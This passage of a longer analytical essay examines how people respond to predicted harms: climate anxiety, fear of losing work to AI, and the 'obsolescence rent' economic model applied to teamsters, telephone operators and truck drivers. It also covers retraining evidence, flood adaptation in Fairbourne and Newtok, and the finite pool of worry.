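Young people may wait much longer for the worst climate damage than any factory worker waited for a closure. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The share reporting harm ranged from 26% in the United States to 74% in India and the Philippines.

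That 45% includes anyone who named at least one area of life, such as sleep, schoolwork or having fun, so it doesn't measure illness. Respondents were also asked to attribute the trouble to climate change, and the survey took place during the pandemic, when young people had other reasons to sleep badly. In a larger American survey of nearly 16,000 people of the same ages, published in 2024, 58% were very or extremely worried and 38% reported harm to their daily lives.

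Rates of climate anxiety are much lower when surveys ask stricter questions. Lorraine Whitmarsh and her colleagues (2022) found that more than three-quarters of the British public were worried about climate change, but under 5% had the intrusive thoughts and difficulty functioning that psychologists count as climate anxiety. Their sample included older adults, who tend to be less anxious, but age alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

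Worry often goes with action. Charles Ogunbode and his colleagues (2022) surveyed about 12,000 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. People with stronger negative feelings about climate change did more to protect the environment in 24 of the countries and took part in more activism in 12. Their mental wellbeing was lower in 31. In most of the countries, the same people were both acting more and feeling worse, so the worried don't divide neatly into those who cope and those who are paralysed. Acting may not relieve worry about climate change, since one person's recycling does not make a flood less likely, but a worker who finds a safer occupation has reduced her own risk.

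### AI replacement dysfunction

In 2025 Stephanie McNamara and Joseph Thornton of the University of Florida proposed the term "AI replacement dysfunction" for the distress of people who face losing their work to AI. Its symptoms include anxiety, depression and fears about one's relevance, purpose and future employment. In HR Reporter's *Can AI use harm workers’ mental health?*, McNamara describes it as "a proposed clinical construct". Hartley and colleagues overstate its status when they write that psychiatrists have "identified" a syndrome, because it is not a diagnosis in either of the main psychiatric manuals.

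The evidence that fear of losing work to AI makes people ill is indirect. Studies of workplace closures and job insecurity make it very likely that some people become ill from fear of losing their work, and there is no reason to expect AI to be an exception. These studies don't show that fear of AI produces a distinct illness. Doctors already diagnose adjustment disorder in people who react to an identifiable source of stress with more distress than expected, or who can no longer function normally.

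Researchers could test whether a separate diagnosis is useful by comparing transcriptionists who fear software with miners who fear a closure. If both groups have the same symptoms and respond to the same treatment, the diagnosis adds little. Its name might still encourage people to ask for help. But it might also lead a doctor to treat Denise's worry as a disorder when she has judged her prospects accurately and would benefit more from a clear answer from her hospital about its plans.

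## What workers do before their occupation declines

When an occupation is forecast to decline, some workers leave early or retrain, but the largest adjustment may come from young people who never enter it. They are easy to overlook because no statistic counts the people who considered becoming transcriptionists, for example, and chose something else.

### The pay that a threatened occupation has to offer

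Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, model how people choose an occupation when a new technology may soon destroy much of the demand for it. Each person works for two periods, roughly the two halves of a career. In the basic version, a young person chooses once and has to keep the occupation for both periods. She enters if

(w − ϑ) + δ(E[w′] − ϑ) > 0

- w is the wage today.
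- ϑ (theta) is how much she dislikes the work in each period, measured in money. The model sets the value of her best alternative at zero, so ϑ is also the lowest steady wage at which she would take the job.
- w′ is the wage in the next period, and E[w′] is the wage she expects on average.
- δ (delta) is the weight she gives to money in the next period compared with money today. It lies between 0 and 1.

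The threat enters through E[w′]. In each period there is a probability λ (lambda) that the technology arrives, if it has not arrived already:

E[w′] = (1 − λ) × (wage without the technology) + λ × (wage with it)

Suppose the wage is 1, nobody expects it to change, and δ is 0.9. Expected lifetime pay is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90, and anyone with a ϑ below 1 enters. Then a credible forecast gives a 20% chance that the technology will arrive by the next period and cut the wage to 0.5. The expected future wage falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and expected lifetime pay falls to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. A person with a ϑ of 0.97 would have entered before the forecast, but now she goes elsewhere. To keep the person who was only just willing to enter, the wage before the technology arrives has to satisfy

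w + 0.9 × (0.8w + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.90

which gives a wage of about 1.05. The additional 5% is an obsolescence rent, the extra pay workers require to enter an occupation that they expect to decline. If the technology were certain to arrive by the second half of her career, the wage would have to reach 1.45.

Employers will not usually have to pay the whole rent. As fewer people enter, workers become scarcer and the wage rises, but the people who still enter mind the work less. In the example, the wage would settle somewhere between 1 and 1.05, with fewer workers than before. When the technology arrives, the wage drops below even its new long-run level, because the occupation still includes people who entered before anyone knew the date.

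Pay can rise in a shrinking occupation, so a school leaver who takes the rise as a sign of strong demand could be making a serious mistake.

### Why the occupation gets older

A 25-year-old who enters a threatened occupation risks being stuck in it for decades, whereas a 58-year-old can collect the higher wage and retire. Cavounidis and colleagues capture this by giving each worker a probability π of being able to change occupation halfway through a career, after seeing whether the technology has arrived. An older worker who gets that chance joins if today's wage exceeds her ϑ. A young worker has to allow for the possibility of getting stuck, so she joins only if

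ϑ ≤ [w + δ(1 − π)E[w′]] ÷ [1 + δ(1 − π)]

If the threat has pushed the wage up to 1.03 and half of all workers get the chance to move, a young worker would join only if her ϑ is below about 0.997, and an older worker only if hers is below 1.03. Someone with a ϑ of 1.01 would therefore join in the second half of her career but not in the first. Before the forecast, she would not have joined at either age. On GBH radio (2024), Kevin Lang, one of the economists, imagined an older worker in a worse-paid job noticing what truck drivers earn: "Maybe that's actually a good thing for me to get into."

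If every worker could change occupation at any time, π would be 1 and the forecast would not affect pay or entry until the technology arrived. Workers require the rent because they might be unable to leave, so making it easier to leave should reduce the rent.

The model assumes that everyone knows λ, which is doubtful given how badly the German workers judged their own occupations. But wages can respond even if most workers are badly informed, as long as enough of the people choosing between two occupations have noticed the threat.

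### Horse-team drivers before the truck

Teamsters hauled freight around American cities in horse-drawn wagons. Cavounidis and colleagues date the start of the threat to about 1910, when Americans had registered almost 460,000 cars but only about 10,000 trucks. It was fairly clear that trucks would one day replace horses, but in 1913 *Scientific American* was still comparing the running costs of horses, electric trucks and petrol trucks. The First World War sped up the change, because factories built thousands of trucks for the armies and many of these went on sale to civilians afterwards.

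The researchers counted about 422,000 teamsters in 1910, 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930. The occupation shrank by about a sixth in the 1910s, while trucks were still rare, and by about half in the 1920s, once trucks were common.

The researchers linked men's records from one census to the next. Men who were 20 in 1910 became teamsters over the following decade at about two-thirds of the rate of men who had been 20 in 1900. Young teamsters stayed in the occupation at about 80% of the earlier rate. The oldest men became more likely than in the previous decade both to enter the occupation and to stay in it. General labourers showed no comparable pattern, so this was not a general change among older men. Older men's entry is hard to explain without something like an obsolescence rent, because a lack of newcomers would age a shrinking occupation but would not make older outsiders want to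 join.

The wage evidence is weaker. Union pay scales for teamsters in five cities rose by about 8% relative to similar trades between 1913–16 and 1919, then fell by about 20% in a year. The rise was only marginally significant, and it came during the war, when many things were pushing up wages. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that railway freight tonnage was flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, so demand for hauling had probably not surged. But teamsters' jobs were already under threat in 1913–16, so if they were earning some rent by then, the 8% understates it.

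The teamsters who left went to different places depending on their age. Of those who had moved to another occupation between 1920 and 1930, the shares in three common destinations were:

| New occupation | Men aged 26–35 | Men aged 56–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck or tractor driver | 12.8% | 4.9% |
| Farmer | 9.4% | 19.0% |
| General labourer | 15.3% | 24.9% |

Young men were more than twice as likely as older men to take up the technology that had replaced them. Older men more often went into farming, which was also in decline. An older worker has fewer years to benefit from learning something new, and more to lose by abandoning the skills he has.

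*Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the study, also covers dressmakers and hatmakers, whose customers turned to ready-made clothes from department stores. The proportion of young women in both trades was already falling between 1900 and 1910, before employment halved in the next decade and fell by another third by 1930.

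### Occupations that computers might take over

In a modern test, Cavounidis and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely each occupation was to be computerised, and followed 301 large American occupations from 2005 to 2019. Employment growth was about 3.5 percentage points a year lower in an occupation rated at 100% than in one rated at 0%, a gap of about 39% over the period. Weekly earnings in the occupation rated at 100% grew about 0.4 points a year faster, or about 5% over the period, and its workers' average age rose by almost a year more.

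Employment can fall because employers want fewer workers or because fewer people want the work. Pay should fall in the first case and rise in the second, so the researchers read slower job growth with faster pay growth as a sign that fewer people wanted the work. To exclude occupations that computers had already affected, they repeated the analysis on those that had grown until 2013 and had not shrunk much since. The pattern was weaker but still there.

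Pay in the occupations with high ratings may have risen for another reason. These occupations tended to be badly paid, and in the second half of the 2010s many American states raised their minimum wages while low unemployment also lifted pay at the bottom. The link between the ratings and pay was about three times as strong after 2013 as over the whole period, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a reaction to the forecast. Adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics cut the whole-period estimate by more than half but left the post-2013 estimate unchanged. The evidence for an obsolescence rent is therefore stronger for teamsters than for modern occupations, even though the modern data are far better.

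Truck drivers may now face what teamsters once did. Cavounidis and colleagues found that between 2005–06 and 2015–18, men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to enter trucking, relative to similar occupations, and older men became more likely to enter and to stay. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, entry by men under 30 hardly changed relative to those occupations. They found no clear evidence that trucking employment was falling, and they note that self-driving trucks seem to have been "five years away" for a decade.

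People who expect an occupation to collapse tend not to enter it, so those who work in it will be more sceptical than average that it will collapse, even if nobody has ignored any evidence. Truck drivers who say that self-driving trucks are a distant prospect are therefore not necessarily in denial. The same selection effect may appear in surveys of any threatened occupation.

### Who lost when telephone exchanges became automatic

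Until about 1920, operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were young white women, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer of women. Between 1920 and 1940, its local subsidiaries converted more than half of the network to dial telephones, one city at a time. Each exchange took two or three years to prepare and a few minutes to switch over.

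Cities switched at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares operators in cities that had switched with operators in cities that had not, and with working women from the same neighbourhoods who had other jobs. Women are difficult to link between censuses because most changed their surnames when they married, so the paper uses family trees from a public genealogy website to follow them.

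After a switch, the number of young women employed as operators in the city fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, the women who had been operators there were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be in the job. Most operators left within a decade anyway, so this gap amounts to about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Those who were over 25 when the researchers first observed them were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The women who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected, and were about 10 points more likely to have moved down the pay scale.

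The younger women who would have become operators a few years later did much better. They went into offices and restaurants instead, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the share of young women with jobs hardly changed. However, operators' jobs had made up a small part of young women's employment, and the margin of error is wide enough that the researchers cannot quite rule out a fall as large as the number of jobs lost. Wages in the jobs that replaced operating did not fall noticeably.

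A US Women's Bureau survey, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, including shops, offices and factories. Many of the 78 had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

Unlike the teamsters, young women did not abandon telephone operating in advance. The number of young operators was still growing moderately in the decades before a city switched to dial service. A possible reason, based on the model, is that few entrants expected to stay long enough to get stuck. Internal company memos reported staff turnover of up to 40% a year. The losses fell mostly on the minority who had made operating a career, and who had the most reason to want a warning.

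An occupation's workforce can also age because employers want experienced workers, so ageing alone does not prove that young people foresaw a decline. In the telephone industry, 80% of women operators were aged 16 to 25 in 1910, but only 30% were in 1940. The calls that still needed an operator, such as long-distance calls, were more complicated, and the companies wanted experienced women to handle them. Employers may likewise keep senior programmers or paralegals to check AI output and stop hiring juniors, which would age the occupation even if young people were eager to join.

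### The fall in computer science enrolment

American students may now be avoiding computing jobs threatened by AI. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate programmes have lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%.

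MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes the boom that preceded the fall. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer-science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped by 17% to 555 in 2025. MarketWatch also reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors majoring in computer science but only 34 juniors.

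Money could explain part of this. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists the cost of college and new limits on federal loans to graduate students alongside uncertainty about AI. The loan limits may well have reduced graduate enrolment. But cost is a poor explanation for the undergraduate decline, because total undergraduate enrolment was 0.6% higher than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

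Reactions to forecasts are hard to separate from reactions to the present job market. Employers have slowed their hiring of entry-level developers, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), and seeing last year's graduates struggle can put students off without any forecast. Computer science enrolment also fell for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000, when the threat was a shortage of investors' money. Some decline was also likely after a decade in which a department more than doubled in size. Even after its drop, Tennessee had almost twice as many computer science students as in 2015.

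Starting salaries could help show whether students are avoiding programming because they fear the 2030s or because employers already want fewer junior programmers. Fear alone should force employers to pay more for the juniors they still want, while weaker demand should make pay stagnate or fall along with the number of jobs. The slowdown in hiring suggests that weaker demand is at least part of the reason, in which case students are responding to a decline that has already begun.

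A student choosing a degree in 2026 will start work around 2030, so she has to forecast the job market she will enter. If directing AI turns out to require many programmers, students who chose computer science despite the warnings will be scarce and well paid. Students who avoid computer science because of AI may still be at risk, since many other degrees that lead to office work are exposed too.

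### Whether fear leads to retraining

A young person gives up fairly little by choosing a different first occupation, while someone who already has an occupation must give up pay or free time to change it. It is less clear that fear leads people to make that change.

In a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, 30% feared losing their jobs to technology, and these workers were more likely than others to intend to learn new professional skills in their free time. The link was particularly strong among people who felt in control of their lives, according to the University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain*. Marta Golin, a researcher on the study, suggests enrolling workers in training automatically, with the right to opt out, since the people least likely to act on their own may need it most.

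Golin also ran an experiment that casts doubt on whether fear causes the intention. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54. On average, they estimated a 35% chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years. The researchers then showed about half of them their own estimate next to the average estimate that people in their occupation had given in an earlier survey. Some were told that this average came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs, but the stated source made no clear difference.

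Among people with similar jobs and backgrounds, those who were more afraid of losing their jobs to automation were much more inclined to act. On an index combining intentions to retrain, change occupation and join a union, people certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than people certain of keeping them. But showing people a figure 100 percentage points above their own estimate hardly changed the index, with a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations. People rarely adopt a new figure completely. Still, if fear had caused these intentions, and people had moved even a third of the way towards the new figure, the index should have risen by about 0.29.

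The experiment did change other answers. Among people whose figure was at least 50 points above their own estimate, the stated likelihood of joining a union rose by 9.3 points. They also preferred an average income tax rate about 4 points higher and a larger universal basic income. Among people whose figure exceeded their estimate by less, interest in unions rose by 2.8 points. Intentions to retrain or change occupation did not change.

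People who learned that the threat was larger than they had thought turned to other people for protection. That may be sensible, because someone who cannot tell which occupations will be safe in ten years gains little from choosing a training course now, while a union contract or a more generous state protects her whichever occupations decline. The German workers did become somewhat more interested in training after reading experts' ratings of their occupations, perhaps because those ratings described what machines could already do.

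Intentions are only a rough guide to behaviour, because people can say "70% likely" in a survey without having to act on it. Bachmann and Klauser (2024) found in *How do workers react to increased job loss fears?* that workers whose fear increased were more likely to change jobs and occupations, but no more likely to take part in training.

Several things could explain why fear makes people move but not train. A new job pays from the first month, while a course takes time and often means losing income before it leads to any earnings. The coal miners in Appalachia gave this as one reason for not taking classes. Employers also organise much of workers' training, and they have little reason to train people they expect to lay off. Training may also reduce fear. Kohlrausch and Rasner (2014), in *Workplace training in Germany and its impact on subjective job security*, found that workers felt more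 secure after workplace training, in both the short and long term. If some people train because they are afraid and then feel safer, many trained workers will appear unafraid in a survey, and the effect of fear on training will look smaller than it is.

Import competition and robots may also affect workers' fears differently. Bachmann and Klauser found that fear of losing a job from any cause rose with import competition and was slightly lower where robots were more common. Changing employers may be enough for a worker whose factory is losing business to a foreign rival, but not for one whose whole occupation is threatened. For her, their finding on occupational moves is the more encouraging one. Not all the workers who changed occupation can have moved to something better, though, since some people do so because they have no other choice.

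### Advance notice

A layoff notice, unlike a forecast, gives workers a definite date to plan for. American law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff or plant closure.

Advance notice helps workers mainly by letting them look for work while still employed. Christopher Ruhm (1994), in *Advance Notice, Job Search, and Postdisplacement Earnings*, found that American workers who had at least two months' written notice earned roughly 10% more in their next jobs than similar workers who had none. But employers did not choose at random whom to warn, and those that gave long notice may also have given their workers better training or references.

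British evidence is similar. *The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss* (Miele, 2024) found that workers who expected to lose their jobs could move to new ones without a spell of unemployment. But their mental distress rose sharply before the old job ended, consistent with other research on threatened workers. Their partners' mental health did not measurably worsen.

For most people, avoiding unemployment seems worth two months of distress. A vague warning that lasts for years is worse, since it causes distress without telling anyone when to start applying for jobs. Denise's hospital could improve on the forecast by telling its transcriptionists how many of them it expects to employ in each of the next three years and promising to update them if that changes.

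### Whether retraining pays

The evidence on retraining comes mostly from people who have already lost their jobs. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) followed laid-off workers in Washington State, some of whom enrolled at community colleges. A year of classes raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. The gains came mostly from technical, mathematical and scientific courses, a year of which raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women. Other courses raised earnings little or not at all.

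Whether gains of that size are worth the cost depends on the worker's age. For a woman who earns $40,000 and will retire at 65, a 13% gain is $5,200 a year, so a year of study brings her about $68,000 if she is 52 and $26,000 if she is 60. Taking the year off work costs her $40,000 in lost pay, which she would recover at 52 but not at 60. At either age she would do better to study in the evenings, or to wait until after a layoff, when studying full time no longer means giving up a salary. Like the older teamsters who went into farming, a 60-year-old may be right to settle for the nearest job that will last until retirement.

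The researchers in Washington adjusted for each worker's earlier earnings, but workers chose whether to study, and those who enrolled may have been more determined. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) addresses this problem by studying Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some of the officials who decided which groups of workers qualified were more lenient than others, so luck partly determined who got help. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not.

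The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, either because the other workers caught up or because the new skills lost their value too. The second possibility is more worrying for someone retraining because of AI. The programme combined training with income support, so Hyman's result does not show that a course alone would have worked. It does suggest that a successful programme can include paying people while they study, which answers the coal miners' most practical objection.

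## What households and communities do about predicted climate damage

A homeowner on a flood plain must decide whether to spend money now to reduce a loss that may come later, much as a worker must decide whether to retrain. Climate researchers use "adaptation" to mean preparing for the damage and "mitigation" to mean cutting the emissions that cause it.

Efficacy works differently for adaptation and mitigation. If a family raises its electricity meter above the likely flood level, the meter stays dry whatever the neighbours do. Giving up its car might save two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, out of the roughly 40 billion tonnes that people emit. To adapt, people mostly need to believe that a measure works and that they can carry it out, but to mitigate they also need some confidence in what millions of strangers will do.

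### Who protects their home

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from surveys that ask people how they see a hazard and what they have done about it. Anne van Valkengoed and Linda Steg (2019) pooled 106 such studies from 23 countries and compared 13 factors. Protective behaviour was most strongly associated with self-efficacy, belief that the measure works, worry and similar feelings, and belief that other people were taking precautions too. Perceived risk was a weaker predictor than these, and knowledge of the hazard and past experience of it were weaker still.

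Worry is different from perceived risk, since a homeowner can accurately put her chance of a flood at 1% a year and not worry about it. The findings on efficacy agree with the extended parallel process model. The finding on other people is harder to fit, because the model doesn't account for neighbours. A homeowner who sees a floodgate on the house next door has reason to think both that the danger is real and that ordinary people can get one fitted.

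These are correlations, and taking a precaution can change the beliefs that led to it, just as training can make workers feel safer. A survey may then find that people who have fitted barriers see little risk, even though they fitted them because they saw a risk. Taking a precaution can also raise self-efficacy, because people who have installed a pump know that they can do it.

Belief in climate change does not reliably predict what people do at home. In *Relationships between climate change perceptions and climate adaptation actions*, Van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg (2022) found that belief was associated with supporting adaptation policies and looking for information, but only inconsistently with planning measures such as a green roof.

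### Following households over time

In *(Almost) all Quiet Over One and a Half Years*, Seebauer and Babcicky (2020) surveyed 554 flood-prone households in Austria twice, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect. They tested whether fear or perceived risk in the first survey predicted protective measures in the second, and vice versa. They found very few effects in either direction. The main exceptions were denial and reliance on public protection, both of which discouraged protective measures.

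However, Austria had no flood disaster and no new flood policy between the two surveys. If neither beliefs nor behaviour change, surveys cannot show whether one affects the other. The results are therefore weak evidence that perceived risk does not matter, but they suggest that people's attitudes to a hazard seldom change on their own.

The Netherlands had a major flood in July 2021. *It's not just risk—it's responsibility* (Sirenko and Filatova, 2026) compared survey answers from 1,251 people in 2020 and 420 others in 2023 about six flood-protection measures, such as raising the electricity meter or fitting valves that stop water coming back up the pipes. Intentions to take these measures were 11.6 percentage points lower after the flood. People were also less worried, and only 2–5% had already taken any given measure. By 2023, the most consistent predictor of intending to take a measure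 was the belief that dealing with floods is partly the individual's responsibility. This belief had an odds ratio of 2.4, which would raise a 20% chance of planning a measure to about 38%.

Sirenko and Filatova also report a 12-point shift towards holding the government responsible, but this shift is doubtful. The 2020 survey used a five-point scale, while the 2023 survey asked people to divide 100 points among eight kinds of organisation and people, so the researchers had to convert one format into the other. They calculated that the government's average share of the responsibility was 66.6% in 2020 and 65.5% in 2023.

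The flood hit Limburg, in the south-east, but the surveys covered the south-west, so most respondents had probably seen it only on the news. Endendijk, Rodriguez Castro and colleagues (2025) surveyed homeowners in several countries whose houses did flood that month. Those who received insurance compensation were more likely to take protective measures soon afterwards. Money probably helps most when a house is already being repaired.

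People's intentions to protect their homes predict action as poorly as their intentions to retrain. In repeated surveys of more than 5,000 German households, many planned to protect their homes against floods or heat but later had not done so. Household characteristics explained very little about who would follow through.

Relying on public protection can be sensible. A family behind a dike that almost never fails gains little from raising its electricity meter, as long as somebody keeps maintaining the dike.

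### Fairbourne

Fairbourne, a seaside village of several hundred people in Gwynedd, north-west Wales, stands on low ground behind a bank of shingle. A shoreline management plan predicted that it would be lost to the sea from about 2055, and public bodies began to prepare for "managed retreat", which would move all the residents and amenities inland. According to the Cambrian News, it emerged in 2013 that nobody would maintain the flood defences. The plan was to "decommission" the village by 2054, and people began to call its residents Britain's first climate refugees.

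Residents learned the decommissioning date long before they learned any other details. ITV News (2023) reports that nobody told them how the process would work or whether they would get compensation. At first, officials told them they would have to pay to demolish their own homes.

The damage to house prices started at once. In a council debate on the 2020/21 budget, according to the Cambrian News, speakers claimed that prices had already fallen by a third and asked for lower council tax in the village. That figure comes from a political argument, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a year in a Fairbourne house is worth £6,000, and buyers value each year's use 4% less than the one before. A house that lasts for ever is then worth 6,000 ÷ 0.04, or £150,000. If the owner will lose it after 40 years without compensation, its price today should fall by

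1 ÷ 1.04⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

At a discount rate of 3%, the model predicts a 31% fall in house prices. At 4% with only 20 years left, the predicted fall is 46%. The model predicts no fall if the government credibly promises to buy every house in 2054 at the price of a similar one elsewhere. Residents also reported that buyers had trouble getting mortgages, which would push prices lower.

People who owned houses when the forecast came out bore the loss, even if they expected to sell or die long before 2054. Later buyers paid less, so a 70-year-old buyer might benefit, much like the older men who became teamsters when younger men avoided the job.

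Residents fought the plan, pointing out that the village had not flooded since the 1920s and that the authorities had not singled out other coastal and riverside communities in the same way. Stuart Eves, a local community councillor, told The Independent that Gwynedd's leaders had "damned the village with their rhetoric of doom". Cambrian News' *Fairbourne* reports that his council asked for a review and then a reversal of the decision. In June 2023 the authorities dismissed an alternative plan that leading scientists had endorsed, and one villager told the Cambrian News that residents had not ruled out a claim for reparations.

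The point about past floods is weak, because the forecast is for a higher sea than the one that spared Fairbourne. The point about unfairness is stronger, because officials presented the forecast together with a decision not to pay to keep the sea out, and a resident could accept the forecast and still oppose the decision. Anger at the officials was also more than a way of controlling fear, because they had some power over the outcome.

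The official position has since softened. A November 2022 newsletter, quoted in the Cambrian News, said there were "no current plans to decommission the village". It acknowledged the harm that talk of 2054 had done and mentioned significant revisions to climate predictions since 2018. Gwynedd Council now says it has no formal plan to decommission Fairbourne and does not fund defences there, since they are the responsibility of Natural Resources Wales. More recently, contractors have reshaped the shingle bank to keep it effective in storms.

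It is unclear how much of this the residents achieved and how much followed from the new predictions. "No current plans" is much weaker than a promise to defend the village. Homeowners in Fairbourne still don't know whether anyone will hold back the sea in 2060, and they can't expect a plan for compensation if nobody has a plan to move them.

### A village that chose to move

Residents of Newtok, a Yup'ik village of about 350 people in western Alaska, voted repeatedly from the 1990s on to move to Mertarvik, a site on higher ground nine miles away. The ground under Newtok was thawing, and the Ninglick River was eroding about 70 feet of its bank each year. In 2003 Congress approved a land swap that gave the village the new site. The first families moved in 2019 and the last in about 2024.

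The villagers chose the new site themselves, so they had far more control than the residents of Fairbourne, who learned when they would have to leave but not where they would go.

People in Newtok and Fairbourne were also attached to place in different ways. Newtok's people could move together and stay within reach of their hunting and fishing grounds. Their families had moved with the seasons until the mid-twentieth century, when the government built a school and the settlement grew up around it. Many people in Fairbourne had retired there to live beside the sea, and they could not do that if they moved inland. *One foot in the sea* (Arnall, 2026) describes how the people of Borth, another village on the Welsh coast, find joy and inspiration in the place even as they adapt to rising water.

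Compensation is the weakest part of the Alaskan case. No federal agency was responsible for moving villages, so Newtok had to combine grants from many sources, and families waited more than twenty years in houses that were falling apart. Reporters who visited Mertarvik in 2025 found some of the new houses already deteriorating.

The danger was also easier to see in Newtok than in Fairbourne. Newtok's residents could see the riverbank getting closer each year, while the sea in Fairbourne looked much as it always had. So Newtok might have chosen to move even if officials had treated it as badly as they treated Fairbourne, and Fairbourne might have refused even a generous offer.

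### Why one household's emissions seem not to matter

Mitigation gives a household no such visible return. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide. A family that saves two tonnes a year by giving up its car prevents $400 of damage a year, so the sacrifice is worthwhile for the world if it costs the family less than that. But the benefit is spread over eight billion people, so the family's own share is far less than a cent. People who have given up on the climate often seem to conclude, wrongly, that because cutting their emissions brings them no noticeable benefit, it benefits no one.

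Many people will contribute to a common cause if they think others are contributing. Our World in Data summarises a survey in which Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Of the respondents, 69% said yes, but on average they guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. The survey also found that 89% wanted their government to do more.

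Saying yes to an interviewer is free, however. Perhaps people who guessed 43% were thinking about how many would really pay, and if so, they may have been closer to the truth than the survey. Drilled describes how researchers compare people's answers with their donations, and in an American sample, those who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. So the answers are related to what people give, but they don't show that 69% would pay every month for years.

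Some of the gap may come from people guessing near the middle when they don't know. The Canadians in Ross's survey gave almost the same figure, 42%, for the share of their compatriots who had given up on climate action. A guess of about 40% looks pessimistic in both cases because it underestimates support and overestimates despair. This can't be the whole explanation, since people did guess higher in countries where more citizens were willing to act.

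In Andre and colleagues' data, each extra percentage point in people's estimate of how many others were willing to give went with a 0.46-point increase in their own willingness. If the estimate caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point underestimate would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people also judge others by themselves, so part of the link must come from generous people tending to guess high.

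In an American study, Andre and three colleagues told some participants how many of their fellow citizens were trying to fight global warming. These participants then gave more to a climate charity than the rest, and the effect was strongest among people sceptical of climate change. A later trial in 63 countries, led by Madalina Vlasceanu, tested eleven short messages, including one that corrected people's beliefs about public opinion. None of them made people do more of a dull task that paid for planting trees. Correcting these beliefs probably helps a little, mainly with actions that take little effort.

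### The finite pool of worry

Even people willing to act may have other worries. Elke Weber and other psychologists have proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, which they call the finite pool of worry, so concern about a new danger reduces concern about old ones. The main evidence in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber 2006) is an experiment in which Argentine farmers made planting decisions for imaginary seasons and rated their worries from 0 to 10. In one version, they also received a forecast of La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that was bad for their crops. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing in politics had changed.

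The pandemic was a much larger test. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, followed opinion in the United States, Italy and China, and found that as people worried more about Covid-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. Of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change, three did not change and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing "climate" fell by more than half.

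The British survey tests the original idea only indirectly, because it measured how serious people thought the problem was, not how much they worried about it. Twitter data give the idea more support, since climate tweets contained less fear and anger as Covid cases and deaths rose. But people who kept tweeting about the climate during the pandemic may differ from those who stopped.

War does not seem to reduce worry about the climate. According to *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 EU countries between January and autumn 2022, though that summer's severe heatwave and drought in Europe may explain the rise. For *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme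 weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. Anxious people may report both more disruption from the war and more worry about the weather, but if war used up people's capacity for worry, those it affected most should have been less worried.

Surveys that ask people to rank their concerns give a different impression. *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* (Collins, 2025) reports an Ipsos survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, in which 52% named war among their top three concerns and 31% named climate change. Someone who can name only three concerns has to drop one to add another, even if the dropped one worries her as much as before. This suggests that attention is much more limited than worry.

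Weber also describes single action bias, the tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, because the step relieves the worry. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to buy crop insurance, though this might be sensible, since a farmer with a full grain store needs insurance less. Radiologists are a clearer example, because they often stop looking for other abnormalities on an X-ray once they find one.

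### What carries over to the loss of an occupation

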